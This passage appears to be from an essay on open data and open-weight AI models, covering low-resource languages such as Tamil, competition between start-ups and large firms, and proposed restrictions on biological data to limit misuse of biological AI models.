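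Speakers of smaller languages may have no good model at all without enough public data, and the Agaram team had too little of it in Tamil. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments and donors support training data in local languages as public infrastructure. In a foreword to the report, the United Nations University's rector cautions that people who lack computing power and expertise may still be unable to use an openly licensed system. Open data is necessary in such places, but it is only a small part of the remedy.

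Open models and datasets also help competitors of the largest companies. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that open models give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they would otherwise not have. Public datasets similarly help companies train their own models, as Pleias does with Common Corpus. Large companies use public datasets too. Solaiman and colleagues note that EleutherAI's Pile contributed to Meta's LLaMA. Open datasets make it cheaper to enter the market, but a company with more chips can still do more with the same data.

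People who favour restrictions on biological data mostly accept this. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes an appeal by more than 100 researchers to prevent the misuse of biological AI. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that the proposed controls would cover only a narrow band of data. Supporters of the controls also argue that they could make other kinds of openness safer. If the data needed to give a model a dangerous ability is hard to get, developers have less reason to withhold the model's weights.

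That is a strong reply to anyone who defends openness in general, since a Tamil translator or a start-up loses nothing when a laboratory restricts its measurements of a dangerous virus. It is less reassuring to virologists, who would bear nearly all the burden. They also have reason to ask whether the band would stay narrow, because officials risk a disaster if they approve too much but only a slowdown in research that few outsiders would notice if they restrict too much. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want clear definitions, and experiments that compare models trained with and without a given type of data to find out which types matter. Only a handful of such experiments exist so far, and they support restricting some viral data much more strongly than they support any particular boundary between the five levels.
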